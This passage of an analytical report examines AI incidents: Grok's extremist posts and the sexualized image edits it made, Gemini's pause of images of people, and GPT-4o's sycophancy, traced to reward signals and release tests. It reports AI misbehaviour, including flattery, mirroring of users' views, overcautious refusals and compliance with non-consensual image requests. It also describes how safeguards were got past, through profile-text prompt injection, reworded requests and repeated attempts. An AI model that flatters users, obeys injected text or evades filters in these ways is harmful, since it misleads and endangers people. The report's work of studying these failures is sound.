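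Like the other fix, the rule against searching is superficial, because the posts about MechaHitler can still be found. It also makes Grok less useful to someone who asks what it did in July 2025, because that is a question about its behavior, and under the prompt Grok must disregard the news reports that would answer it.

### Was it the prompt or the model?

xAI's July statement blamed the instructions and cleared the underlying language model. Musk said something quite different at about the same time. On 12 July he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" Grok and MechaHitler. He had spent several hours on the system prompt, he said, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level." By the foundation model he meant the base model. Musk promised that the next one, which he called V7, would be much better.

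Timing is the best argument for xAI's explanation that the instructions caused the posts. Grok had been answering people on X for months, and its praise of Hitler appeared while the old instructions were in use. A model's weights don't change on their own. The argument would be stronger if xAI had changed nothing else that week, but Musk had just announced an improved Grok, and xAI had edited the published prompt over the weekend.

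The two statements may not conflict, since an instruction can set off a failure that training made easy. The Hitler posts came from Grok 3, while Musk was writing three days after the launch of Grok 4 and may well have been working on that model. He was also explaining why no prompt he tried avoided both kinds of failure, while xAI was explaining why one prompt had failed on one day.

Researchers could measure how easily instructions pushed Grok into extremism. They could give other companies' models the same three lines and X threads. If those models became rude but didn't recommend Hitler, Grok's training would be a large part of the cause. They could also run Grok 3 under a few dozen harmless-looking instructions about tone. If only xAI's three lines produced extremism, that would strongly support the company's account. If many of the instructions did, deleting three lines could not have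 been enough. To test Musk's claim about garbage in the data, xAI would have to give the old instructions to a model trained on cleaner text.

xAI was in a position to do all of this. Outsiders could have tried the first two, since xAI had quoted the three lines and still offered Grok 3 to developers in early 2026. The hard part for them would be the threads, because xAI deleted the posts.

Without those experiments, there is still some indirect evidence. The New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, to Grok under xAI's system prompts from different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method, which comes close to recreating the older versions of the chatbot. By 11 July, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon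 Musk's preferences* (2025), xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, which Musk presumably didn't want. So the prompt can change Grok's politics considerably but doesn't reliably control the direction, which supports Musk's complaint about the limits of instructions. However, the test covered ordinary political opinions, which are very different from praise of Hitler.

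*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested Grok 3 in February 2026 by simulating users with different political identities who discussed abortion with the model through xAI's developer API. Grok 3's answers averaged 9.2 on the study's scale of positions with strongly liberal users and 5.1 with moderately liberal users. With the strongly liberal users, it took a position in only 4% of opening replies, but in 56% of replies by the third exchange. In July 2026, Grok 4.3 averaged 4.4 and 5.1 for the same two groups, so most of the difference had gone.

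Each average rests on a few dozen answers scored by a single AI judge, and abortion is a normal subject of political disagreement. But seven months after xAI deleted the line about reflecting the tone of a post, Grok 3, the model behind the July posts, still seems to have adjusted its position to whoever was talking. If it did this without being told to, the line amplified a tendency the model already had. Neither study shows that Grok 3 was especially prone to antisemitism, which would have to be true for Musk's remark about garbage to be right.

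### What came back

In November 2025, France opened an investigation into Holocaust denial that Grok had posted in French, according to Swindle in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. The subject was the same as in May but the language was different, and the three lines had been gone for four months. This counts as a recurrence because the failure returned under a different trigger, and it suggests that xAI's July change did not address everything that produces such posts.

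Failures like this seem to be rare as a share of what Grok writes. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations that included Grok between March and October 2025. Detoxify, a program that scores text for abuse, flagged 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09%. Three people then read every flagged reply to see what had led to it, and two patterns stood out. In some cases, a user had asked Grok to play a character, such as a translator who talks like Snoop Dogg and swears. In others, Grok had picked up the hostile tone of the user it was answering.

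xAI's line about tone would produce the second pattern, but Grok may have behaved this way without it. One of the abusive replies quoted in the study includes the date 17 March 2025, nearly four months before the July update. That doesn't settle whether the behavior came from the model itself, since the instructions xAI later called outdated may still have been in use in March.

The 0.09% rate is also certainly too low. Detoxify flagged no identity attacks, even though the period includes 8 July. xAI had been deleting the worst posts, and Migliarini and colleagues could only collect what was left, so they treat their rate as a lower bound. Obscene language was the largest category, with 150 of the 366 flagged replies. Detoxify might not flag a politely worded argument that the Holocaust never happened, since it would contain no swear words.

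The largest independent test aimed at antisemitism came from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against it. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, all after the July fix. The prompts imitated ordinary users and covered anti-Jewish ideas, anti-Zionist ideas and extremism more generally. Researchers tested each topic with survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and images, for 15 tests in all.

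Grok came last with 21 points out of 100, against 80 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude. According to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford'*, Grok got full marks on survey questions about anti-Jewish bias and nearly full marks on those about anti-Zionist bias, but scored zero on five of the 15 tests. Apparently it could reject an antisemitic claim when asked about it directly, but often failed to when the claim appeared in a document or a longer task. A developer who checked the July fix only by asking Grok what it thinks of Hitler would have missed these failures.

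The score has several limits. The ADL graded models on whether they recognized harmful ideas and argued against them, so a chatbot lost points for neutrally summarizing a hateful pamphlet, a much milder fault than bringing up Jewish surnames unasked. People also disagree about which criticism of Zionism counts as bias. All six models had gaps. The index can't show whether xAI's changes helped, because there was no matching test from before July. It is also out of date as a guide to the current product, since Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, was already testing Grok 4.6 in August 2026.

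That same month Grok was again publishing posts its owner would not have approved. X users found that if they put a sentence in their profile and got Grok to repeat it, the bot would post it under its own name. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reported the first wave of these posts, which included false accusations against Musk and a call for violence against him. Grok's own explanation was a "prompt-injection glitch," according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026).

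xAI had heard about this kind of weakness long before. In December 2024 a security researcher warned that details from a user's account, which xAI placed in Grok's prompt, could steer its answers, and Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, passed on the complaint that the company had closed every report as merely "informational."

It's debatable whether the August posts count as a recurrence of July 2025. A bot that repeats what a user tells it to repeat hasn't shown an extremist tendency, and neither did Copilot when it played along as SupremacyAGI. But xAI said in July 2025 that the old instructions had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts." A year later, text written by users could still control what it published, though that text now came from the profile instead of the thread. xAI had removed a sentence that made the problem worse, but Grok still didn't reliably distinguish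 text it should obey from text it had only been shown.

### What the published prompts let outsiders check

xAI deserves credit for publishing its prompts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* found in May 2025 that, of the major companies it checked, only xAI and Anthropic did so. xAI keeps the collection on GitHub, covering both its chat assistant and the bot on X.

Outsiders have used the published instructions to check xAI's changes for themselves. The Verge reported the "politically incorrect" edit on 7 July, a day before the posts about Hitler. The Times could compare versions of Grok from different months, and Willison could read the wording of the Grok 4 patches on the day xAI announced them.

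Because the prompts are published, researchers can also test whether a change to them can be detected from the answers alone. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, asked Grok 4 the same general questions under its published prompt and under a copy altered to favor a conservative Christian outlook. Their software turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each set of answers, and measured the gap between the averages. It then shuffled the answers between the two sets many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. The method flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompt had changed and none of the 13 in which it hadn't.

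Anyone could run a check like this every day on a chatbot whose prompt is secret, but it would not have explained the May or July incidents. The method can detect even changes that don't affect the chatbot's opinions, and it can't distinguish a new prompt from a new model. Outsiders still need the prompt's text to find the cause. Kröger and Barkett wanted to use the real prompt from May but couldn't, because xAI never released it.

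The published prompts had a worse gap in July. Willison noticed that the line about offending politically correct people appeared nowhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published up to then. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested that it update the collection automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Anyone looking there for an explanation on 8 July would have found the weekend's edit about politically incorrect claims, which Czopek's article pointed to two days later. If xAI's later account is correct, the text that caused the posts was not in the published prompts, and people who relied on them blamed the wrong text.

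The published prompts are even less useful for checking Musk's explanation, which depends on what the model was trained on. That training has also had some political direction. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cites internal documents, obtained by Business Insider, in which xAI told the people labelling its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology" and to avoid racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia. Outsiders can't tell how those labels affected the model. In December 2025, the *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gave the company a score of zero for disclosing which data from its own products it trains on. Outsiders can therefore confirm that xAI deleted a sentence from the prompt, but they can't check the training data for the garbage Musk blamed.

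## Blocking outputs and withdrawing features: image tools, 2024 to 2026

Half a year after xAI deleted the instructions it blamed for Grok's extremist posts, Grok caused a new scandal when X users had it turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualized images. According to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026), xAI called the episode "isolated" and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards." It did not blame the prompt this time. Image tools rely on filters for much of their safeguarding.

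### How a filter checks an image

A chatbot's image tool often combines two models. The language model turns the user's message into a description, and an image model turns the description, along with any uploaded photograph, into a picture. The developer can install a check at three points:

- Before any picture exists, a classifier can estimate how likely it is that the user's text asks for something forbidden.
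- When the user uploads a photograph, software can compare it with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, and a classifier can estimate whether it shows a real person or a child. Fingerprints only catch pictures that someone has already reported.
- After the image model has finished, another classifier can look for nudity, for example, and withhold the picture. This check is the hardest to talk around, since the wording of the request no longer matters.

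Each classifier produces a score, and the software blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer sets. Lowering the threshold lets fewer abusive images through but blocks more harmless ones.

It is hard to block abusive image edits without also blocking many harmless ones. Suppose a tool receives a million edits a day, 1% of them abusive, and its filter catches 95% of the abusive edits but also blocks 2% of the rest. The filter would miss 500 abusive edits and block 9,500, along with 19,800 harmless ones. About two thirds of the blocked edits would be harmless, and the users who made them would complain. Users can also get past a filter by trying repeatedly, because an image model produces a different picture each time. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

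A filter that examines only images can't tell whether the person pictured has consented to an edit. A woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit and a stranger who wants to humiliate her may upload the same photograph and ask for the same edit. The developer must either trust what users claim or block every such edit of a real person, including legitimate ones.

Users can get past a request filter by rewording, because the classifier learned from examples and an indirect description may resemble none of them. They can also switch to an interface that lacks the filter. Grok answers public posts on X through its own account, and is also available in a private tab inside X, in a standalone app and on a website. A filter on one of these does not cover the others, and the image model can still make the picture.

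If a company releases a model for anyone to download, other people can remove its filter. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai's Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) reports allegations that Stability AI released its image model Stable Diffusion 1.0 with protections that other developers could bypass, and later weakened stronger guardrails because users complained. Stability AI has said that for version 2.0, in November 2022, it filtered sexual images out of the training data, a deeper change than checking outputs. Two weeks later it released version 2.1 with a looser filter, explaining that the strict one had also wrongly removed many ordinary pictures of people and made the model worse at drawing them.

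### What X restricted, and where

*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the abuse began soon after X launched an image-altering feature in late December 2025. Grok published the resulting images on X. By 2 January the French government was calling some of them "clearly illegal," and Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted that they appeared to break xAI's own use policy, which prohibits sexualizing children. The policy was not reliably enforced.

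The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that users were at one point generating 190 sexualized images a minute, Social Media Today reported. AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris, analyzed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire," most of them women. About 2% appeared to be minors. Musk at first defended users' right to generate whatever the law allowed.

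X then restricted the tools in two steps.

| Date | Restriction | Who it applied to | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | On X, only paying subscribers could have Grok make or edit images | All users of X | Subscribers could still request sexualized edits, and the app and website stayed free |
| 14 January 2026 | Grok's account stopped editing photos of real people into revealing clothing | All users, including subscribers | Grok's tab in X, the app and the website |
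| 14 January 2026 | Grok's account and its tab in X stopped generating real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | Users in places where such images are illegal | Other countries, the app and the website |

X presumably chose the paywall because it expected subscribers, whose names and card details it has, to behave better. Lawmakers and victims called the paywall "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*, 2026). The paywall also covered only X. TechSpot pointed out that people who paid nothing could still generate images in the standalone app, which doesn't share them publicly. Futurism, citing WIRED, reported that the free website was still producing extremely graphic material, including images of apparent children.

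The second announcement, which Kapoor quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026), was worded narrowly. The worldwide ban applied to "the Grok account," which posts in public, and the ban for particular countries also covered "Grok in X." X didn't name those countries or mention the app or the website in either ban.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. The Philippines also blocked it. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X's announcement. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, called X's measures "a welcome development" in an update to its 12 January notice (Ofcom, 2026) but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong.

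### What testers found afterward

Reuters tested the new limits, as reported in The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked Grok for sexualized or humiliating versions. They made up stories in which the person was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not consented. They didn't request full nudity or sex acts.

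Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) from Reuters reporters. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), but Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. With so few prompts, a drop that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. X may also still have been introducing the new limits during the first round, but that can't explain Grok's compliance in the second.

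Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of the images, so the restriction worked in the place that had caused the outcry. This matters to victims because a picture posted under someone's own photograph spreads much faster than one made in private. But a person with a grudge could still make the picture in private and post it.

Only seven of Grok's replies described a request as inappropriate. Some of its other failures to comply were generic error messages or pictures of different people, apparently invented by the model. A separate filter that stopped a request would produce an error message, while a model trained to refuse would more typically give an explanation, but outsiders can't be sure which mechanism was at work. The reporters gave near-identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This was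 a fairly easy test, since the prompts stated that the person hadn't consented, but Grok usually complied despite the same statement.

In June 2026 WIRED found dozens of sexualized images and videos of celebrities, and of at least one member of Congress, on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) added that guides to bypassing the limits were circulating openly. According to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), users had replaced direct requests with veiled descriptions, a tactic that any request filter is vulnerable to. Some of the pictures were stylized and some looked like photographs. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

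Deleting a link addresses the hosting of an image but not its generation. A filter on finished pictures should have caught the realistic ones however users phrased their requests, so xAI either had no such filter at that point or had set its threshold high. Musk has said Grok may allow nudity at the level of an R-rated film, and the product has offered a "spicy" mode. A tool that permits nudity has to work out which bodies belong to real people, which is much harder than blocking all nudity.

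### Investigations and lawsuits

By early December 2026 neither the European Union nor Britain had reached a decision on X. The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case covers, among other things, whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before deploying them. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." Vergnolle also cites internal documents that put Grok's safety team at two or three people for most of 2025.

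In Britain, Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and reported no finding yet. Like the January restrictions, the law leaves a gap around the standalone Grok service. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it couldn't investigate that service's creation of illegal images, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with one another or find through search. The country's privacy regulator opened its own inquiry that month into whether xAI had built adequate safeguards into Grok.

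In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. X responded with a long statement about protecting children. In the class action that also names Stability AI, one plaintiff, a minor, says a relative used Grok to make thousands of abusive images of her. SpaceX told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including those about Grok.

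xAI has also tried to put the responsibility on users. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly generating child sexual abuse material with Grok, the company's first case of this kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Both can be at fault, of course. A user who makes such images commits a crime, but the same user apparently got nowhere with prompts like these elsewhere, if the Reuters test is a guide.

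In another lawsuit, a proposed class action described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the plaintiff alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok make abusive images and then trains it on them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Accused of Ingesting Real Child Abuse Material* (2026) reported a further allegation that xAI's training data included confirmed abuse material. Grok's output can't prove these allegations, because an image model can combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures. If they are true, filtering outputs would not fix the source of the problem, and later models could inherit it.

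Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* sets out fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, says providers may still sell a system if it has adequate technical safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. A company can therefore comply by using filters that work, without removing the model's ability to make the images.

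### Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

At the start of February 2024 Google added an image generator to its chatbot Gemini. Users found that it drew people of various ethnicities as German soldiers of the Second World War and as America's founding fathers. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

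Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, published an explanation the next day. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for football players, for example, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range," he wrote. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan attributed these wrongful blocks to the model, not to a separate filter.

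Google didn't say which part of the system it had tuned. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, suggested to the Washington Post that the software might be adding diversity terms to users' prompts without showing them. Such a step would be quick to remove. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said within days that the feature should return in a few weeks.

On 28 August 2024, after six months, Google announced that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a new model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers who wrote in English. Google credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, clearer product principles and red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its faults). Gemini would still not make photorealistic images of identifiable people, depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes.

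Withdrawing a feature blocks every request, however users phrase it, including harmless ones. Google accepted that drawback until it had something different to release.

### Which company reached the cause?

Google came closer to addressing the root cause. It named a cause in its own tuning, replaced the model and tested the new one before people could use it again. Historical pictures of that kind haven't caused a second outcry on the same scale. This is decent evidence that Google addressed the cause, but not proof, because it never published what it did to the tuning.

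Google's tuning was meant to correct a bias in image models. They learn from pictures in which doctors are mostly men and poor people are mostly African, and without adjustment they reproduce that pattern. The rule Google used applied too broadly and created a new fault, and the older one remains. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that Google's newer image tool, Nano Banana Pro, answered requests about volunteers helping children in Africa mostly with images of white women surrounded by Black children.

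xAI had a harder problem in one respect. Google could drop a layer it had added, but the ability to alter a photograph of a person is what an image editor is for, and rival tools very probably have it too. Removing it would mean retraining the model or giving up edits of real people. For a misuse like this, a filter that covers every entry point and checks the finished picture might be good enough, even though it is a surface fix.

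The January restrictions fell well short of that. They were strictest on the public account, where outsiders could count the images, and looser or absent where only the person making the request would see them. Reuters could reproduce the problem two weeks after the new limits, and WIRED could still document it in June, which doesn't fit xAI's explanation of an isolated lapse. Vergnolle argues that the guardrails "were removed, or never built," and Canada's privacy commissioner reached a similar preliminary view, that xAI may have broken federal law by not building in proper safeguards from the start. The commissioner added that there was no evidence yet that the new restrictions worked.

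## Rolling back and retraining: GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT far more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The fault began in post-training, whereas xAI attributed Grok's failures on X to a line in the instructions or a gap in the safeguards. OpenAI explained the episode in more detail than Microsoft or xAI explained theirs, and reporters later interviewed dozens of OpenAI employees, so outsiders can trace the fault from ChatGPT's replies back through the release tests to the training.

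### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it improved "both intelligence and personality." Users soon posted its replies. Willison (2025) reproduced one in which ChatGPT told someone planning to sell an excrement-themed gag gift that the idea was "genius." *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), mentions a user who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential."

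OpenAI later acknowledged that GPT-4o had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and reinforced negative emotions, which could put people's mental health at risk.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model. On Tuesday afternoon, Altman wrote that the rollback had reached all free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

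OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, it published a longer account that described a specific mechanism.

### How user approval outweighed the main signal

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check."

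An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. If a user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan, a candid reply might score 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on the main signal and *w* on approval, the candid reply's total is 0.7 + 0.5*w* and the flattering reply's is 0.4 + 0.9*w*. The flattering reply has the higher total when *w* is above 0.75.

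If two proposed training changes each raised the weight of approval by 0.4, starting from zero, engineers who tested either change alone would see the candid reply score higher than the flattering one, 0.90 to 0.76. With both changes, the weight would be 0.8 and the flattering reply would score higher, 1.12 to 1.10.

The total scores only say which reply the training favors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far the model's behavior then moves. They study a standard form of reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward but charges the model for straying from its starting point. At the optimum, the training has multiplied the probability of each reply by *e* to the power *β* times its reward, and then rescaled the results so that they add up to 1. The number *β* stands for how hard the training pushes. If the invented model flattered in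 20% of its replies beforehand and *β* is 10, the example gives these results:

| Weight of approval | Total for the candid reply | Total for the flattering reply | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 6% |
| 0.75 | 1.075 | 1.075 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 40% |

One change raises the share of flattering replies from 1% to 6%, an increase a tester might attribute to chance. Both changes together raise it to 23%, which is higher than before the training started.

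Shapira and colleagues also prove a more general condition for real models, which choose among countless replies. Gentle training increases flattery if flattering replies earn more reward on average than corrective ones. Hard training can increase it even if they earn less on average, because a few flattering replies with extremely high scores come to dominate. The effect is largest where the model was undecided and almost disappears where it was already sure of its answer. In their experiments, rewards often favored agreement, and this shifted the model's behavior in every setup. They didn't have OpenAI's reward signals, so they can show that OpenAI's explanation is possible but can't confirm it.

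The explanation also assumes that users reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested this on three collections of human choices between chatbot replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a collection from annotators in five countries. Many of these preferences were harmless, since people who are right should get agreement.

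In the Meta study, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral question or a dispute with another person, and by 7.8 points on disputed factual claims. They seem to like agreement in general, but much more when they are wrong about how to treat other people. The five-country annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply in the moral and interpersonal cases. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs buttons, since ordinary users ask their own questions there and vote for the answers they like. OpenAI wrote after the rollback that it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice."

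Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, had similarly argued at the time of the rollback that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. The Meta results fit this explanation only partly, because Anthropic's raters also chose as if they had written the request, but their preference for agreement was weak (3.4 points) in these moral cases.

OpenAI had seen memory, another of the April changes, worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the Meta study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The test profile differs from ChatGPT's memory feature but does a similar job, so the result makes memory a more likely contributor than OpenAI suggested.

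GPT-4o had learned to please users well before April. In a Wall Street Journal story that Low (2025) reposted under the title *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, people who worked on the model described a method called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization." ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily with LUPO hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected in public voting on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, the thumbs signal was added to an existing reward for approval, much like the second change in the example.

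How much each change contributed is still unknown. OpenAI wrote only that each "may have played a part" and has published no test that separates their effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that it had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. xAI could check its suspect lines by deleting them, but changes to training are much more expensive to check. Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight training runs.

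### Why the release tests passed it

OpenAI had four kinds of checks before a release. The update generally did well on the first, fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly dealt with users trying to do harm. Experienced staff also talked with the model to see how it felt to use, which the company called a "vibe check." In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

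None of these checks measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already had a rule against flattering people, and OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The A/B test was misleading because OpenAI was using users' reactions to judge a model that it had just trained to get good reactions. In the invented example, users rate the flattering reply 0.9 and the candid one 0.5, so a test that counts approval will favor the flattering model.

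Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI chose the version it released. Engineers made many candidates, narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. Users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. How often users returned had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI had therefore selected for approval twice, once in training and again when it chose which version to release. Shapira and colleagues prove a related result for single answers. If a system writes several replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, flattery becomes more common whenever flattering replies are overrepresented among the highest-ranked ones.

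In the vibe check, however, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on what the team told its colleagues. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, but three employees told the Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

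Both statements could be true if the word came up on Slack but never in the formal test results, but the employees' account makes OpenAI's decision look worse. Most releases probably make some tester uneasy, and a company that stopped for every vague feeling would release very little. A team that had named the problem and started discussing it was giving a much clearer warning. OpenAI went ahead because users in the A/B test had liked the model, and later said this was "the wrong call."

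### What each response reached

The Sunday edit to the system prompt was a superficial fix. It replaced an instruction to "match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Willison (2025) published both versions of the prompt, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT.

Many people blamed the old line in the system message. An OpenAI employee had encouraged this view by writing that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects." OpenAI later said that the line was not to blame and that the edit was a temporary workaround. Other observers pointed out that the line had been there much longer than the problem. Less than three months later, xAI blamed Grok's extremist posts partly on a similar instruction to reflect the tone of a post. Such a line may do little in one model and a lot of damage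 in another, depending on which behaviors training has made easy to trigger.

For about a day, ChatGPT ran a model that had learned to flatter users, with an instruction in its system prompt not to. OpenAI later wrote in the GPT-5 system card that system prompts have a more limited effect than post-training.

The rollback is harder to classify. It removed the weights that the new thumbs signal had shaped, so it was a root-cause change for the jump in flattery on 25 April, but it did much less about ChatGPT's sycophancy in general. The restored version, called GG internally, dated from late March, and OpenAI described its behavior as "more balanced." But Altman had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

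GPT-4o showed signs of trouble before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. At least one of those conversations, with a teenager who took his own life in April, had begun in March. The extent to which ChatGPT caused such crises is disputed, and OpenAI says it isn't known. But rolling back to a March model could not have fixed any problems that already existed in March.

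OpenAI also declared an internal emergency, a "code orange," and put more people on the problem, according to the Journal story that Low reposted. It made a deeper change with GPT-5 in August. OpenAI scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations typical of real use, then used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early trials, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

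OpenAI meant this change to address the root cause by altering the rewards that produce flattery. It resembles a remedy from Shapira and colleagues, who calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the invented example with an approval weight of 0.8, flattery has a reward advantage of 0.02, so a penalty of 0.02 would hold it at the original 20%. OpenAI wanted to reduce sycophancy, which takes a larger penalty.

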